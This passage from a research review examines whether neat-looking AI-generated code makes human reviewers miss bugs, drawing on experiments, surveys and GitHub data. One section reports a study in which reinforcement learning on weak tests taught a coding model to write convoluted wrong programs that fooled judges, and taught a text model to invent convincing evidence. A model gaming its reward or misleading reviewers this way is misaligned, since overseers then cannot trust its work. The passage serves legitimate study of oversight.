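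People adopted more of the AI's code when it had comments (p = 0.027). The difference was about a third of a standard deviation, if the researchers scaled their similarity score in the usual way. Experienced programmers responded to comments about as much as inexperienced ones did. The effect is small beside everything else that influenced adoption: by a rough calculation, comments and experience together explained about 5% of the variation. (The paper gives p = 0.46 for this model as a whole, but its other figures imply about 0.046, so this is probably a misprint.)

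Every AI solution was correct, so nobody could miss a bug by adopting one. Participants could also run their code against ten ready-made tests, so they had good reason to adopt the AI's solution however it looked. The experiment shows that comments encourage people to use AI-written code, but using it was the right decision here.

Whether the same thing would happen with faulty code depends on why comments had this effect. Li and colleagues cite earlier research that supports two explanations. Kolodziej found that people understood commented code faster and more accurately. If that explains the effect, comments might also help a reviewer notice a bug, as the description of `average_recent` could. But Börstler and Paech found that even poor comments made code seem more readable, and comments would reassure reviewers in this way just as well if the code were faulty.

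The two versions may also have differed in more than their comments. The researchers generated them with separate requests, one asking for meaningful comments and the other asking for none, and ChatGPT could have solved the same problem differently each time.

Participants reported how much they feared and accepted AI code generators, but neither attitude was significantly related to how much of the AI's code they used.

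### Complicated code and wrong suggestions

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these experiments, and it did include wrong code. The researchers asked 385 participants to review a change that came with a proposed revision, a small edit that a reviewer can accept or reject with one click. The code was either simple or complex, and a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI system. Some revisions were correct and others were not, so the researchers could separate accepting a wrong revision (a miss) from rejecting a correct one (the equivalent of a false alarm).

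Participants accepted wrong revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The researchers had expected this, reasoning that complex code tires people and leaves them unsure, so they rely on quick judgements and whatever suggestion they are given. The Alarcon group tried to detect this heuristic processing with reading times, whereas this study counted wrong decisions.

A function can have perfect indentation and good names and still contain a dozen branches that a reader has to keep in mind, so the result's implications for AI-written code depend on what "clean" means. If it means simple, the result counts against the claim, because reviewers missed fewer bugs in simple code. If it means well formatted and well named, the experiment doesn't test the claim. It does indicate that a neat look could do the most harm in complicated code, because a reviewer who has lost track of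 a function may have only a first impression to go on, while one who can follow every line of `average_recent` has little need of it.

AI systems could easily produce code that is both neat and complicated, although the comparisons in the previous section gave mixed results on whether their code is more complex than people's.

### Labels and looks

Singh and colleagues found no statistically supported effect of the label, and the effect of complexity did not significantly depend on it either. Because a label changes only what reviewers believe about the code, this result doesn't rule out that AI-written code poses a special problem for them. If the code under both labels is equally neat, any effect of neatness on reviewers is present under both, so comparing the labels can't reveal it.

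In an invented example, a polished look lowers the detection rate by 10 percentage points, and knowing that an AI wrote the code raises it by 10.

| Detection rate | Labelled as human-written | Labelled as AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Untidy code | 60% | 70% |
| Polished code | 50% | 60% |

An experiment on labels compares the two columns and finds a difference of 10 points, but it would find the same difference if polish had no effect. A study of ordinary reviews would mostly compare untidy human code with polished AI code. It would find a detection rate of 60% for both, and researchers might conclude that neither the code's look nor its author affects detection, even though both do.

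Labels are still important for the fourth premise, because distrust of AI is one way in which reviewers might adjust.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earliest of these experiments, in which Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 37 students as they reviewed pull requests. Labels attributed each pull request to a man, a woman or a machine, which in this study was an automated repair tool rather than a language model. The students accepted those attributed to the machine slightly less often.

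A lower acceptance rate does not necessarily mean better reviewing. Suppose that reviewers accept 80% of correct changes and 50% of faulty ones when they think a person wrote them, and 70% and 40% when they think a machine did. They miss fewer bugs in the changes they attribute to a machine, but they also reject more correct changes. The gap between the two acceptance rates is 30 percentage points in both cases, so the reviewers are stricter with those changes but no better at telling correct ones from faulty ones.

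Bertram and colleagues (2020) found a change in where reviewers looked. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers shifted their attention from the code towards its tests when a patch was labelled as machine-generated. This makes sense if the tests are good enough to expose the bug.

The best evidence that labelling code as AI-written can help comes from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), who had 28 participants check and repair code generated by GitHub Copilot. Some of them knew that an AI had written it. Rahman and colleagues report that those who knew put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that they had a higher mental workload, and that the experiment used short pieces of code in a laboratory. The participants had to work out what was wrong with the code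 to repair it, whereas a reviewer can approve a change without doing so.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that participants were also poor at recognising machine-written code unaided. People may not notice the distinctive AI style that Improta and colleagues measured with software. Distrust of AI can protect reviewers only if they can tell, or are told, that an AI wrote the change.

### More time on the same code

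Khojah and colleagues tested the effect of labelling code as AI-generated. They showed four Python files, presented as pull requests, to 32 practitioners who averaged seven years in the industry. Programmers had written all the code before ChatGPT and Copilot existed. In two of the files, a comment attributed one or two passages to CodeForgeAI, a fictional tool, and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Only some participants saw the label on any given passage.

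Participants looked longer at a passage when it had the label. On one six-line passage that usually took about 15 seconds, they spent 5 seconds more. On a 25-line passage, they spent 15 seconds more, an increase of 60%. Viewing time differed little for very short or simple passages.

The researchers also measured saccades, the eye's jumps between fixations. Short jumps usually mean that someone is reading line by line, and long ones that they are scanning or skipping. The label did not affect saccade length. Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on the labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly, even though many participants said in interviews that they had been more careful.

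That conclusion relies heavily on one measure. A reviewer who reads every line as usual, then stops to think about whether a condition is right, is being more thorough without making shorter jumps. Khojah and colleagues cite Chandrika and colleagues, who found that time spent looking at buggy code correlated with the number of bugs found, so the extra seconds might have been useful.

The researchers planted three or four faults, such as a wrong variable or a missing check, in each file they describe in detail, so they could have tested this. However, they told participants that they would not assess performance, and they did not count the faults each person found. The experiment therefore provides no data on misses or false alarms.

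Besides identifying the code as AI-generated, the label highlighted the passage on the screen and contained the prompt. Of the 32 participants, 14 said they had used the prompt in their review. Some treated it as a requirement and went back and forth between it and the code. In one file, the prompt asked for a conversion from Celsius to Kelvin, but the function's own description mentioned Fahrenheit, so reviewers who saw the label had an extra chance to notice the mismatch. Part of the additional review time may have come from comparisons like this rather than from general suspicion of AI.

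The interviews suggest one reason why labels might change attention without changing the average decision. Twenty participants said they applied the same criteria to all the code. The other twelve changed their criteria, but in different ways. Those who trusted AI expected its logic to be sound and looked for poor style, while those who distrusted it checked the logic. A label could therefore help some people find bugs and hinder others.

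A label can also change how reviewers interpret a surface cue. One game developer said they would assume there was a reason for strangely complex code if a person had written it, but the same complexity would immediately seem odd in an AI-written function. If other reviewers think this way, an AI label could make them more sensitive to odd-looking code, but it would not help them find a bug in code that looks ordinary.

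Knowing that an AI wrote the code changes how reviewers direct their attention, but affects their decisions less consistently. Labeling the code as AI-written affected decisions in Alarcon, Walter and colleagues' study of repaired C code, but had no detectable effect on them in Singh and colleagues' experiment.

Singh and colleagues' null result carries the most weight because their experiment was the largest and counted right and wrong decisions, but it does not rule out a modest effect. If about half of the 385 participants saw each label and each made one decision, the experiment would usually have detected a 14-percentage-point difference in how often they accepted a revision, but could easily have missed a 5-point difference. The result for misses alone is less certain because only some participants saw a wrong revision.

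### A model trained to pass a quick check

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested a possibility related to Parris's idea that training on human approval teaches models to hide failures. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it often uses an automatic substitute for the human judges.

For programming, Wen and colleagues used simple tests as a substitute for human judgement. In a pilot study, they noticed that people who judged programs often wrote a few such tests, 2.4 per program on average. They therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem, meaning the two that the model's earlier programs had passed most often. The correlation between this reward and human judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between different people's judgements and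 higher than the 0.49 between human judgements and the programs' true correctness.

The model was the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder, which the researchers had first trained on correct solutions to difficult programming problems. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs it had written before or after the reward training. They had ten minutes for each program, could write and run their own tests, and did not know which version of the model had written it. The researchers used a much larger set of tests, about 34 per problem, to check whether each program was correct.

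| | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgements overall | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Misses, as a share of wrong programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

The programs were hardly any more likely to be correct after the training, but the students' approvals rose by 14.3 percentage points and their wrong judgements by 14.4. Wen and colleagues do not report false alarms separately. But because the share of correct programs barely changed, nearly all the additional mistakes must have been misses, with false alarms staying about the same.

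Nine of the ten students made more mistakes after the training, though with so few people the overall increase was only just significant (p = 0.049). The extra missed bugs were not due to carelessness, since the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained model's wrong programs looked less clean than the original model's, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so a neat appearance probably does not explain why they misled people. In one pair, the original model's program put its faulty logic in a short function called `check`, where a reader could easily find it. The trained model's program had no such function and used nested loops and conditions. It passed all the tests the student wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the original model's program.

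Wen and colleagues think the students could not follow these programs and so had to depend on tests, which the model had learned to pass. The bug in the sensor function could survive this kind of training because a simple test would probably supply enough readings. The model would then earn its reward without handling the rare case of too few readings.

The training also made a useful clue rarer. The students often began by looking for code that might fail at the edges of its input, such as a line that reads an item before the start of a list. The original model made obvious mistakes of this kind. The trained model made fewer, so this habit was less useful on its code and the students missed more bugs. Unlike neatness, this clue is not a surface cue, because a reader has to understand what the line does to recognise the danger.

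This is good evidence that reviewers can become worse at judging a model's code even when the code looks no better. It also fits Singh and colleagues' finding that complexity leads people to accept wrong revisions. In both experiments, people approved more of the wrong answers when the code was hard to follow, though that should have made them more cautious.

The result applies to one small model and one artificial reward. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for passing the full set of tests, it became more accurate, and its wrong programs misled people far less often. Because the effect depends on how developers train a model, we cannot estimate from this experiment how often today's coding agents mislead reviewers. The experiment also did not compare AI-written programs with human-written ones.

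### Polished explanations

Wen and colleagues found something closer to polish when they repeated the experiment with written answers. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with the model's argument for it. One version of the training took its reward from a model of people's preferences between chatbot responses, and it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained model contradicted itself less and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics.

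Kabir and colleagues (2023) had earlier compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with those on Stack Overflow. Wen and colleagues cite this study as showing that people approve flawed answers if they are wordy. Such answers may contain code, but they also contain explanations, and a fluent explanation could lead readers to approve code they haven't checked. Pull requests often have written descriptions too, so experiments that show people only the code wouldn't measure any reassurance that comes from the description.

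According to Rahman and colleagues, 47 people did programming tasks involving security in an experiment by Perry and colleagues, and those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. The participants were not reviewing someone else's change, and the difference in security could come from the assistant's suggestions being worse, from people checking them less, or both.

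All three studies used older models, so their error rates are not estimates for current ones. They still show that when people rely on a language model, their confidence may not match the correctness of their work.

### The experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would vary the code's appearance and its label separately while keeping the bugs the same. Researchers could take 16 short functions and write a correct and a faulty version of each, in both a tidy and an untidy form, with names like `average_recent` in one and `avgLast` in the other. They would check that the two forms behave identically, then label the code as written by a person or an AI system, which makes eight combinations for each function. Each reviewer would see every function once, in a randomly chosen combination.

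Reviewers would have to say where the bug is and what it does. Otherwise a reviewer who rejected `avgLast` for its indentation would seem to have found the faulty division. Any bug reported in a correct version would count as a false alarm.

The experiment should also separate the two effects of neatness, making code easier to read and making people check it less. One way is to let some reviewers stop whenever they like and have the others spend a fixed time on each function. If neatness only makes code easier to read, both groups should find more bugs in neat code than in messy code. If it also makes people check less, the reviewers who can stop early should gain less from neat code than the others, and might even miss more bugs in it.

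| Result when reviewers can stop early | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| More misses in polished code under both labels | A neat look reassures people, and knowing that an AI wrote the code does not protect them |
| More misses in polished code only under the human label | A neat look reassures people, but an AI label is enough to correct for it |
| Fewer misses in polished code under both labels | The benefit of readable code outweighs any reassurance |
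| Fewer misses under the AI label, but more false alarms | Reviewers have become stricter, and not necessarily better at finding bugs |

Such an experiment is feasible. To have an 80% chance of picking up a fall in the detection rate from 60% to 50%, researchers would need about 780 judgements of faulty code, half of them on tidy versions. Testing whether an AI label removes a fall of that size would take about 3,100. If each reviewer judged eight faulty functions and eight correct ones, this larger test would need roughly 390 people, about as many as Singh and colleagues recruited. In practice it would need somewhat more, because one person's judgements tend to resemble one another, and more again if the researchers also compared free and fixed reading times.

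The experiments so far each have some of the necessary parts.

| Experiment | Tidy and untidy versions | Human and AI labels | Bugs present | Misses counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albayrak and Davenport | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Singh and colleagues | No, simple and complex | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Only comments | No | No | No |
| Khojah and colleagues | No | AI label or none | Yes | No |
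| Wen and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Singh and colleagues come closest to testing whether tidy-looking AI code affects how well reviewers find bugs, but they compared simple code with complex code. A direct test would compare tidy code with untidy code. It would be better still to test all four combinations, since reviewers may be most likely to miss bugs in code that is neat but complicated. Albayrak and Davenport did compare tidy and untidy code, but only with first-year students.

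Even the full design would not test one part of the fourth premise, which is how quickly reviewers change their habits. It gives each reviewer a mixture of tidy and untidy code in a single session, so it measures only the habits they bring with them. To measure how quickly those habits change, researchers could have people review a long series of functions and tell them after each one whether they had missed a bug. Untidy functions would be more likely to contain bugs in the first half of the series, and every function would be polished in the second. If reviewers missed more bugs just after the switch but recovered within a few dozen functions, the problem would be real but temporary, at least for reviewers who find out about their mistakes. In ordinary work, reviewers may not learn about a missed bug for months.

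## What reviewers do with AI-written changes in real projects

Participants in those experiments mostly judged code in short sessions, and nobody would have to maintain the code. Reviewers in a real project face a queue of changes, often know who is responsible for each one, and can adjust their habits over months.

### A theory built from blog posts and forum threads

Agarwal and colleagues used what practitioners write about code review to explain how coding agents change it. They collected 38,709 documents, mostly Reddit threads but also engineering blogs, company articles and technology journalism. After filtering out those that weren't about code review, they drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. A language model attached short labels to passages in the sample, with a quotation for each label so that a person could check it. The researchers then turned nearly 5,000 labels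 into a theory of 26 factors and 67 links between them, mostly by hand, with some help from the model.

Surface plausibility is one factor in the theory, which proposes that reviewers examine plausible-looking code less closely, so they find fewer bugs and approve changes faster. One practitioner wrote that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard", and another complained that senior engineers were approving idiomatic code with subtle bugs.

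Some of the quotations describe a different problem, in which a bug looks so much like correct code that even an attentive reviewer misses it. Agarwal and colleagues call this camouflage, but their formal proposition covers only the loss of depth. More careful reading might not help much with camouflage, although it would fix inattention.

In the theory, a sceptical reviewer reads AI code more deeply, takes longer and finds more bugs, so scepticism can compensate for surface plausibility. Whether it compensates fully depends on how strong it is. The reviewer in an earlier example gained 10 percentage points of confidence per line and stopped at 80%, before she reached the faulty fourth line of the polished function. If knowing that an AI wrote the function lowers her starting confidence from 60% to 50%, she reads three lines and still misses the bug. She reaches the fourth line only if her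 starting confidence drops to 40%. According to the theory, polish itself also weakens scepticism, while seeing an AI system give different answers to the same request strengthens it.

These are untested hypotheses, and Agarwal and colleagues say so. A post about careless approvals shows what its writer believes. Someone who has just traced a failure to clean-looking code may exaggerate how much its appearance mattered, and is unlikely to write about the clean-looking bugs that reviewers caught. Some of the articles come from companies that sell coding agents or AI review tools, and sellers of review tools benefit if customers think human reviewers can't cope. AI systems may also have written some of the documents. A large sample doesn't solve these problems, because many writers can repeat the same idea without checking it.

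### Duplicated code and polite comments

Coding agents sometimes write a new function when the project already has one that does the same job. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, argue that surface plausibility stops reviewers from noticing. They measured duplication in 617 pull requests to crewAI, the repository with the most pull requests in their data. A language model turned each function into a list of numbers, v, so that functions with similar meanings had similar lists even if their wording differed. The score for a pull request was the closest match between any function f that it added and any function g already in the project:

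redundancy = max over all f and g of cos(v(f), v(g))

The cosine is close to 1 when two functions appear to do the same thing. If a pull request adds two functions whose closest matches score 0.2 and 0.7, its redundancy is 0.7. The researchers used a tool to exclude functions that the author had only moved or renamed. Redundancy averaged 0.287 in agents' pull requests and 0.153 in human ones.

Even the agents' average is low on this scale, so most of their pull requests can't have contained a close copy of existing code. The gap came mainly from scores between 0.3 and 0.8, where a function might duplicate another or only follow a similar pattern. Because the score is a maximum, pull requests that add many functions also have more chances to score highly.

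Duplicated code is a maintainability defect, although it can lead to bugs later. If two functions average the sensor readings and a programmer corrects the division in only one, the other will keep returning wrong temperatures.

Huang and colleagues also ran an emotion classifier on reviewers' comments in a wider set of 3,858 Python pull requests. Comments on agents' pull requests showed less anger, disgust, fear and surprise than comments on humans' pull requests. They were more often neutral or joyful, but also sadder. The researchers infer that reviewers are less vigilant when code looks plausible, which lets duplicated code build up unnoticed.

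The tone of a comment doesn't show whether the reviewer noticed the duplication. "Please use the existing function" points out the problem in a neutral tone. Reviewers may also stay neutral because they see little point in getting angry at a machine. Huang and colleagues did not count how many duplicates reviewers pointed out, and they measured duplication in only one of the repositories whose comments they analysed.

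Reviewers might also miss duplicates simply because they mainly look at the lines a change adds or removes, and the existing function may be in a file the change doesn't touch. A badly formatted duplicate would be just as easy to miss. Some reviewers do know about the problem. When Rahman and colleagues asked practitioners what made AI-written pull requests harder to approve, 27% of the 158 who said approval was harder mentioned duplication, needless complexity or other risks to maintainability.

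### What reviewers say they do

Rahman and colleagues asked that question in a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, published in October 2026 in *Plausible Is Not Enough*. About half of the respondents had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Each person answered the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
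| High or very high initial trust that the code is correct | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are what usually justify approval | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| The reviewer's own reasoning through critical cases is what usually justifies approval | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block a change if part of it remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve such a change and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
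| Runs or inspects tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Works through difficult logic mentally | 56.4% | 46.2% |

Overall, 64.9% of respondents reported lower initial trust in AI-written changes, 24.3% the same and 10.9% higher. The question about remaining doubt described code that was probably correct but that the reviewer could not verify in the time available. If reviewers behave as they say, they compensate at least partly for any reassurance they get from code that looks polished.

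However, their answers don't suggest that they check AI-written code in more ways. On average, they chose 2.9 methods of checking difficult logic in AI-written changes and 3.0 in human-written ones. For AI-written changes, more said they run or inspect tests, but fewer said they work through the logic mentally, even though more said their own reasoning justifies approval. If all the tests used long lists, inspecting them would not expose the bug in `average_recent` unless the reviewer noticed the missing case.

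The group published further answers in Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), *Who Pays the Review Cost?* The participants match those in *Plausible Is Not Enough* exactly in number, country and experience, so the two papers evidently share one sample. The researchers asked participants how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automated tests. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

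| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Additional tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Tasks that run at the same time | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The largest drop was for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Refactored code is often tidier by design, so its neatness is weak evidence that it still behaves as before. The gaps at the bottom of the table are small partly because people were already reluctant to accept such changes from human authors. Rahman and colleagues treat all the gaps as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI code emphasised human explanation more and always came second.

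Reviewers may also be learning new surface cues. Almost two thirds said a vague or generic AI-generated description made them more likely to postpone or skip an AI-written pull request. They can notice such a description without working out what the code does, but the survey doesn't show whether pull requests with these descriptions contain more bugs.

### Why stated caution may differ from behaviour

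Both papers rely on self-reports. The questions about human-written changes always came before the matching ones about AI-written changes, on the same page, which makes people more likely to look for a contrast. Participants also knew that the survey compared the two, and few reviewers would want to admit to approving AI code carelessly. The researchers recruited many participants from established open-source projects where they were active, including some who had posted review comments in projects that used agents. Reviewers who pay little attention were probably less likely to be invited or to reply.

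Even honest answers may not predict how a reviewer will read a particular function, because initial trust is an attitude to AI-written changes in general, while a polished look takes effect during reading. A reviewer could distrust AI code and still relax when they see a well-named function with a careful description. As the labelling experiments showed, reviewers may also believe they are being more careful without reading in a visibly different way.

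Blocking a change when in doubt helps only if the reviewer has a doubt. A reviewer who glances at `average_recent` and takes it for a correct average has no reason to block it. The survey result is therefore more reassuring about bugs that make reviewers uneasy than about bugs that look normal.

### Who reviews agents' changes

GitHub records show what people did, but not what they were thinking. Agarwal and colleagues examined 2,860 projects with both human and agent pull requests. In mid-2025, over half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to roughly 12%, close to the steady rate of about 14% for human pull requests. The drop fits the survey's picture of wary reviewers better than the idea that people have stopped checking AI code.

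Among projects that merged some pull requests without review, 69% of agents' test changes, 41% of their refactorings and 25% of their bug fixes went unreviewed, compared with 8% to 14% of human pull requests for the same types of change. Skipping review of test changes is consistent with the survey, in which most people were willing to accept them. The refactoring figure is harder to reconcile with the survey, because only a fifth of respondents would readily accept an AI-written refactoring without an explanation. This only weakly suggests that people are less cautious in practice than they say they are, because the survey and the GitHub data cover different people, and including projects that never skip review would lower these rates.

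The records also show who reviewed the changes. These figures are averages across projects for the whole period, including the early months when review of agents' changes was rarer.

| People who reviewed the merged change | Agents' pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who launched the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
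| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the person who launched the agent counts as an independent reviewer, 65.5% of agents' changes had an independent review, compared with 48.0% of humans' changes. If that person counts as the author, the figure for agents drops to 25.4%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible. The person who launched the agent knows what the change was for, which should help them find bugs, but they may also be eager to finish the task. The survey questions seem instead to describe a reviewer deciding whether to trust AI-written code that someone else submitted.

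Agents' changes were also merged faster than human ones. Between May 2025 and early 2026, the median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours for agents' changes, and from about five hours to eight for human ones. Half of the agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 38% of human ones. Agarwal and colleagues cite two studies of agents' pull requests merged without comments, and neither found that code quality explained the lack of comments.

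Another measure suggests that AI-written code takes more effort to review. Rahman and colleagues report that Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. Agents' changes could still receive fewer comments overall, because a change that nobody discusses has no conversation to count. More rounds might mean that reviewers found more problems, that the agent misunderstood requests, or that people ask for more revisions when a machine does the work.

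*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu and colleagues, 2026) followed individual reviewers over time. Agarwal and colleagues report that these reviewers came to approve more agent-written changes and comment less, which they describe as the opposite of the trend in their own study. But the two studies measured different things, and people could have started reviewing more of the agents' changes while giving each one less attention.

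In an invented example, reviewers look at half of the changes and find 50% of the bugs in them, or 25% of all bugs. Later their reviews get worse and find only 35% of the bugs in the changes they look at, but they catch 31% of all bugs because they now look at 88% of the changes. If their detection rate had fallen to 25%, they would catch only 22% of all bugs.

Approval may have risen and comments fallen because reviewers became careless, but it's also possible that the agents improved, or that reviewers learned which parts needed checking and wrote better instructions. The survey is only weak evidence that people relax with experience. Respondents who had reviewed more AI-written changes showed a slightly smaller drop in trust (a correlation of −0.13), but the difference between experience groups was not significant.

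None of these project records shows how many bugs reviewers missed. A quick merge with no comments could be a careless approval of faulty code or a reasonable approval of a correct one-line change. To find out, researchers would have to track which approved changes later needed repairs, comparing changes of similar size and difficulty.

### How volume and missing intent could cause the same misses

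If reviewers do miss more bugs in AI-written changes, polish may not be the main reason. Of the 158 practitioners who told Rahman and colleagues that AI-written changes were harder to approve, 41% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, 30% unclear intent, 29% code that looks right but is wrong, and 27% the size or number of changes. People could give several reasons, so these percentages don't show how much each problem contributes.

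A larger volume of code could lower the detection rate even if every function looked as messy as `avgLast`. Suppose the invented company's reviewer finds 80% of bugs by close reading and 40% by skimming, but has time to read only 100 of its 200 functions closely. If she chooses those 100 at random and skims the rest, she finds 24 of the 40 bugs, or 60%. An AI system then doubles the output to 400 functions with 80 bugs. She can still read only 100 closely, so she finds 40 bugs, or 50%, and the number she misses rises from 16 to 40.

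In the survey, 78% of practitioners said that the number of pull requests needing review had risen since AI-written ones became common in their projects, including 58% who called the increase moderate or significant. Agarwal and colleagues propose that a heavier load makes reviews shallower and reviewers less motivated to do them well. They also propose that shallow reviewing gives people less practice, so their skills stop growing. Overloaded reviewers would comment less and approve faster, but so would reviewers reassured by clean-looking code.

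A reviewer who reads every line could still miss a bug if they don't know what the code is meant to do. Whether `average_recent` is wrong depends on what it should return when there are too few readings. A reviewer can ask a human author, who may then realise that the division is wrong. If an AI system wrote the function, the person who submitted it may never have considered the case, and asking the AI may only produce another plausible explanation. The reviewer then has to work out the purpose from the rest of the program. Agarwal and colleagues propose that this makes reviews slower, less effective and less motivating. The problem should be smaller when the reviewer is the person who launched the agent and thought about the purpose beforehand.

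These explanations make different predictions, which researchers could test by changing one condition at a time.

| Cause of missed bugs | How it affects reviewers | What should reduce the misses |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | They stop early because the code looks right | Making the same code look less polished |
| Volume | They skim because the queue is long | Giving each reviewer fewer changes |
| Missing intent | They can't tell what the code should do, even after reading it | Providing a reliable statement of its purpose |

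Neat-looking code could also cause more missed bugs when reviewers have more to read. In the heuristic-systematic model, tired people stop checking at a lower level of confidence, so first impressions influence them more. A neat appearance might therefore have little effect on a reviewer with two changes to read, but a much larger one on a reviewer with twenty. If so, shortening the queue would reduce misses even though the code's appearance contributed to them, so researchers would need to vary both appearance and workload in the same experiment.

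## Evidence that can replace the look of the code

Reviewers who stop relying on neatness still have to decide where to read closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with code written by agents. To replace neatness, a cue has to differ between correct and faulty code (cue validity), and reviewers have to respond to it in a way that leads them to bugs (cue use).

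### Highlighting uncertain code

Reviewers could use the model's own uncertainty as evidence. A code editor can highlight every token to which the model gave a low probability. But a token may get a low probability only because there were several good choices. In `average_recent`, the model might give the name `total` a probability of 0.4, because `result` would have worked just as well, and give `window`, the bug in the last line, a probability of 0.99. The editor would then highlight a harmless name and leave the bug unmarked.

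An editor could also highlight the tokens that a person is likely to change before using the code. If most programmers who corrected `average_recent` replaced `window` in the last line, the editor would highlight that word even if the model had given it a high probability.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of highlight. The researchers asked 30 programmers at a large technology company to correct faulty solutions to three easy LeetCode problems, written by Codex, an early OpenAI model. Each programmer worked on one solution without highlights and one with each kind, with up to ten minutes per solution. To decide which tokens people were likely to edit, the researchers had already had six other people correct each solution, and they highlighted any token that at least four of the six had changed. Both kinds of highlight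 covered about the same amount of text.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens that others had edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Programmers finished significantly sooner with highlights based on edits than with highlights based on probability (p = 0.003). They also finished sooner than with no highlights, but that difference was less certain (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed were not significant (p = 0.145). The time limit probably hid part of the effect, because 70% of programmers ran out of time in each of the other two conditions, compared with 44% with highlights based on edits.

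Programmers changed 65% of the tokens marked by edit-based highlights and 47% of the same tokens without highlights. For low-probability tokens, the figures were 26% with highlights and 23% without. People therefore didn't follow highlights blindly. One programmer called the low-probability highlights "noise" because there were so many.

However, the edit-based highlights came close to giving programmers the answer, since other people had already corrected the same code. They were also incomplete in one solution, where they marked a single character. Deleting it was enough to pass the supplied tests but left one edge case wrong. Three of the nine programmers who had this highlight submitted code with that mistake, as did five of the other 21. The three submitted after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 and 9.1 minutes for those who made the mistake in the other conditions. These numbers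 are far too small to show that the highlight made them stop early, but highlighting one part of a function could reassure people about the rest of it.

A practical tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, measured how well several signals do this. GPT-4o and a smaller Qwen model each wrote programs for over 1,300 problems, and stronger models repaired the faulty ones with as few changes as possible. The table shows, for each signal, the probability that a line needing repair was scored as less certain than a line that did not. Guessing would give 0.50.

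| Signal | GPT-4o's code | Qwen's code |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own token probabilities | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Agreement among several attempts at the problem | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| The model's rating of each line when asked | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A classifier trained on a model's internal states | 0.76 to 0.78 | 0.82 to 0.83 |

Token probabilities were thus about as weak a guide as unusual lines were in Ray and colleagues' human-written code, where the equivalent figures ranged from 57% to 65%. The trained classifiers did much better, but only on familiar kinds of problems. When Gros and Devanbu trained them on programming exercises and tested them on functions from GitHub projects, the classifiers scored between 0.57 and 0.66, hardly better than token probabilities (0.58 and 0.63).

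Comparing several attempts at the same code worked better. For example, an AI system could write `average_recent` five times. If three versions divided by `window` and two by the number of readings, the disagreement would point to the last line. If all five made the same mistake, there would be no disagreement to highlight.

A model's uncertainty about a whole program is also a weak guide to whether the program works. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested 17 measures of uncertainty on code from four small open models. Even the best measure for each model and set of problems rated a failing program as less certain than a passing one only 60% to 70% of the time, and no single measure was consistently best. For one task, the model was about equally confident in a correct program that compared every pair of items in a list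 and a faulty one that compared only neighbours. By contrast, *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) reported a strong link between uncertainty and incorrect code, so the value of these measures seems to depend on the model and the task.

None of these three studies tested whether the signals help people. *HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a tool that tries to highlight only the uncertain choices that affect the program's behaviour. A second model judges how much each alternative token would change that behaviour. The programmer can open a list of alternatives with a short explanation of each.

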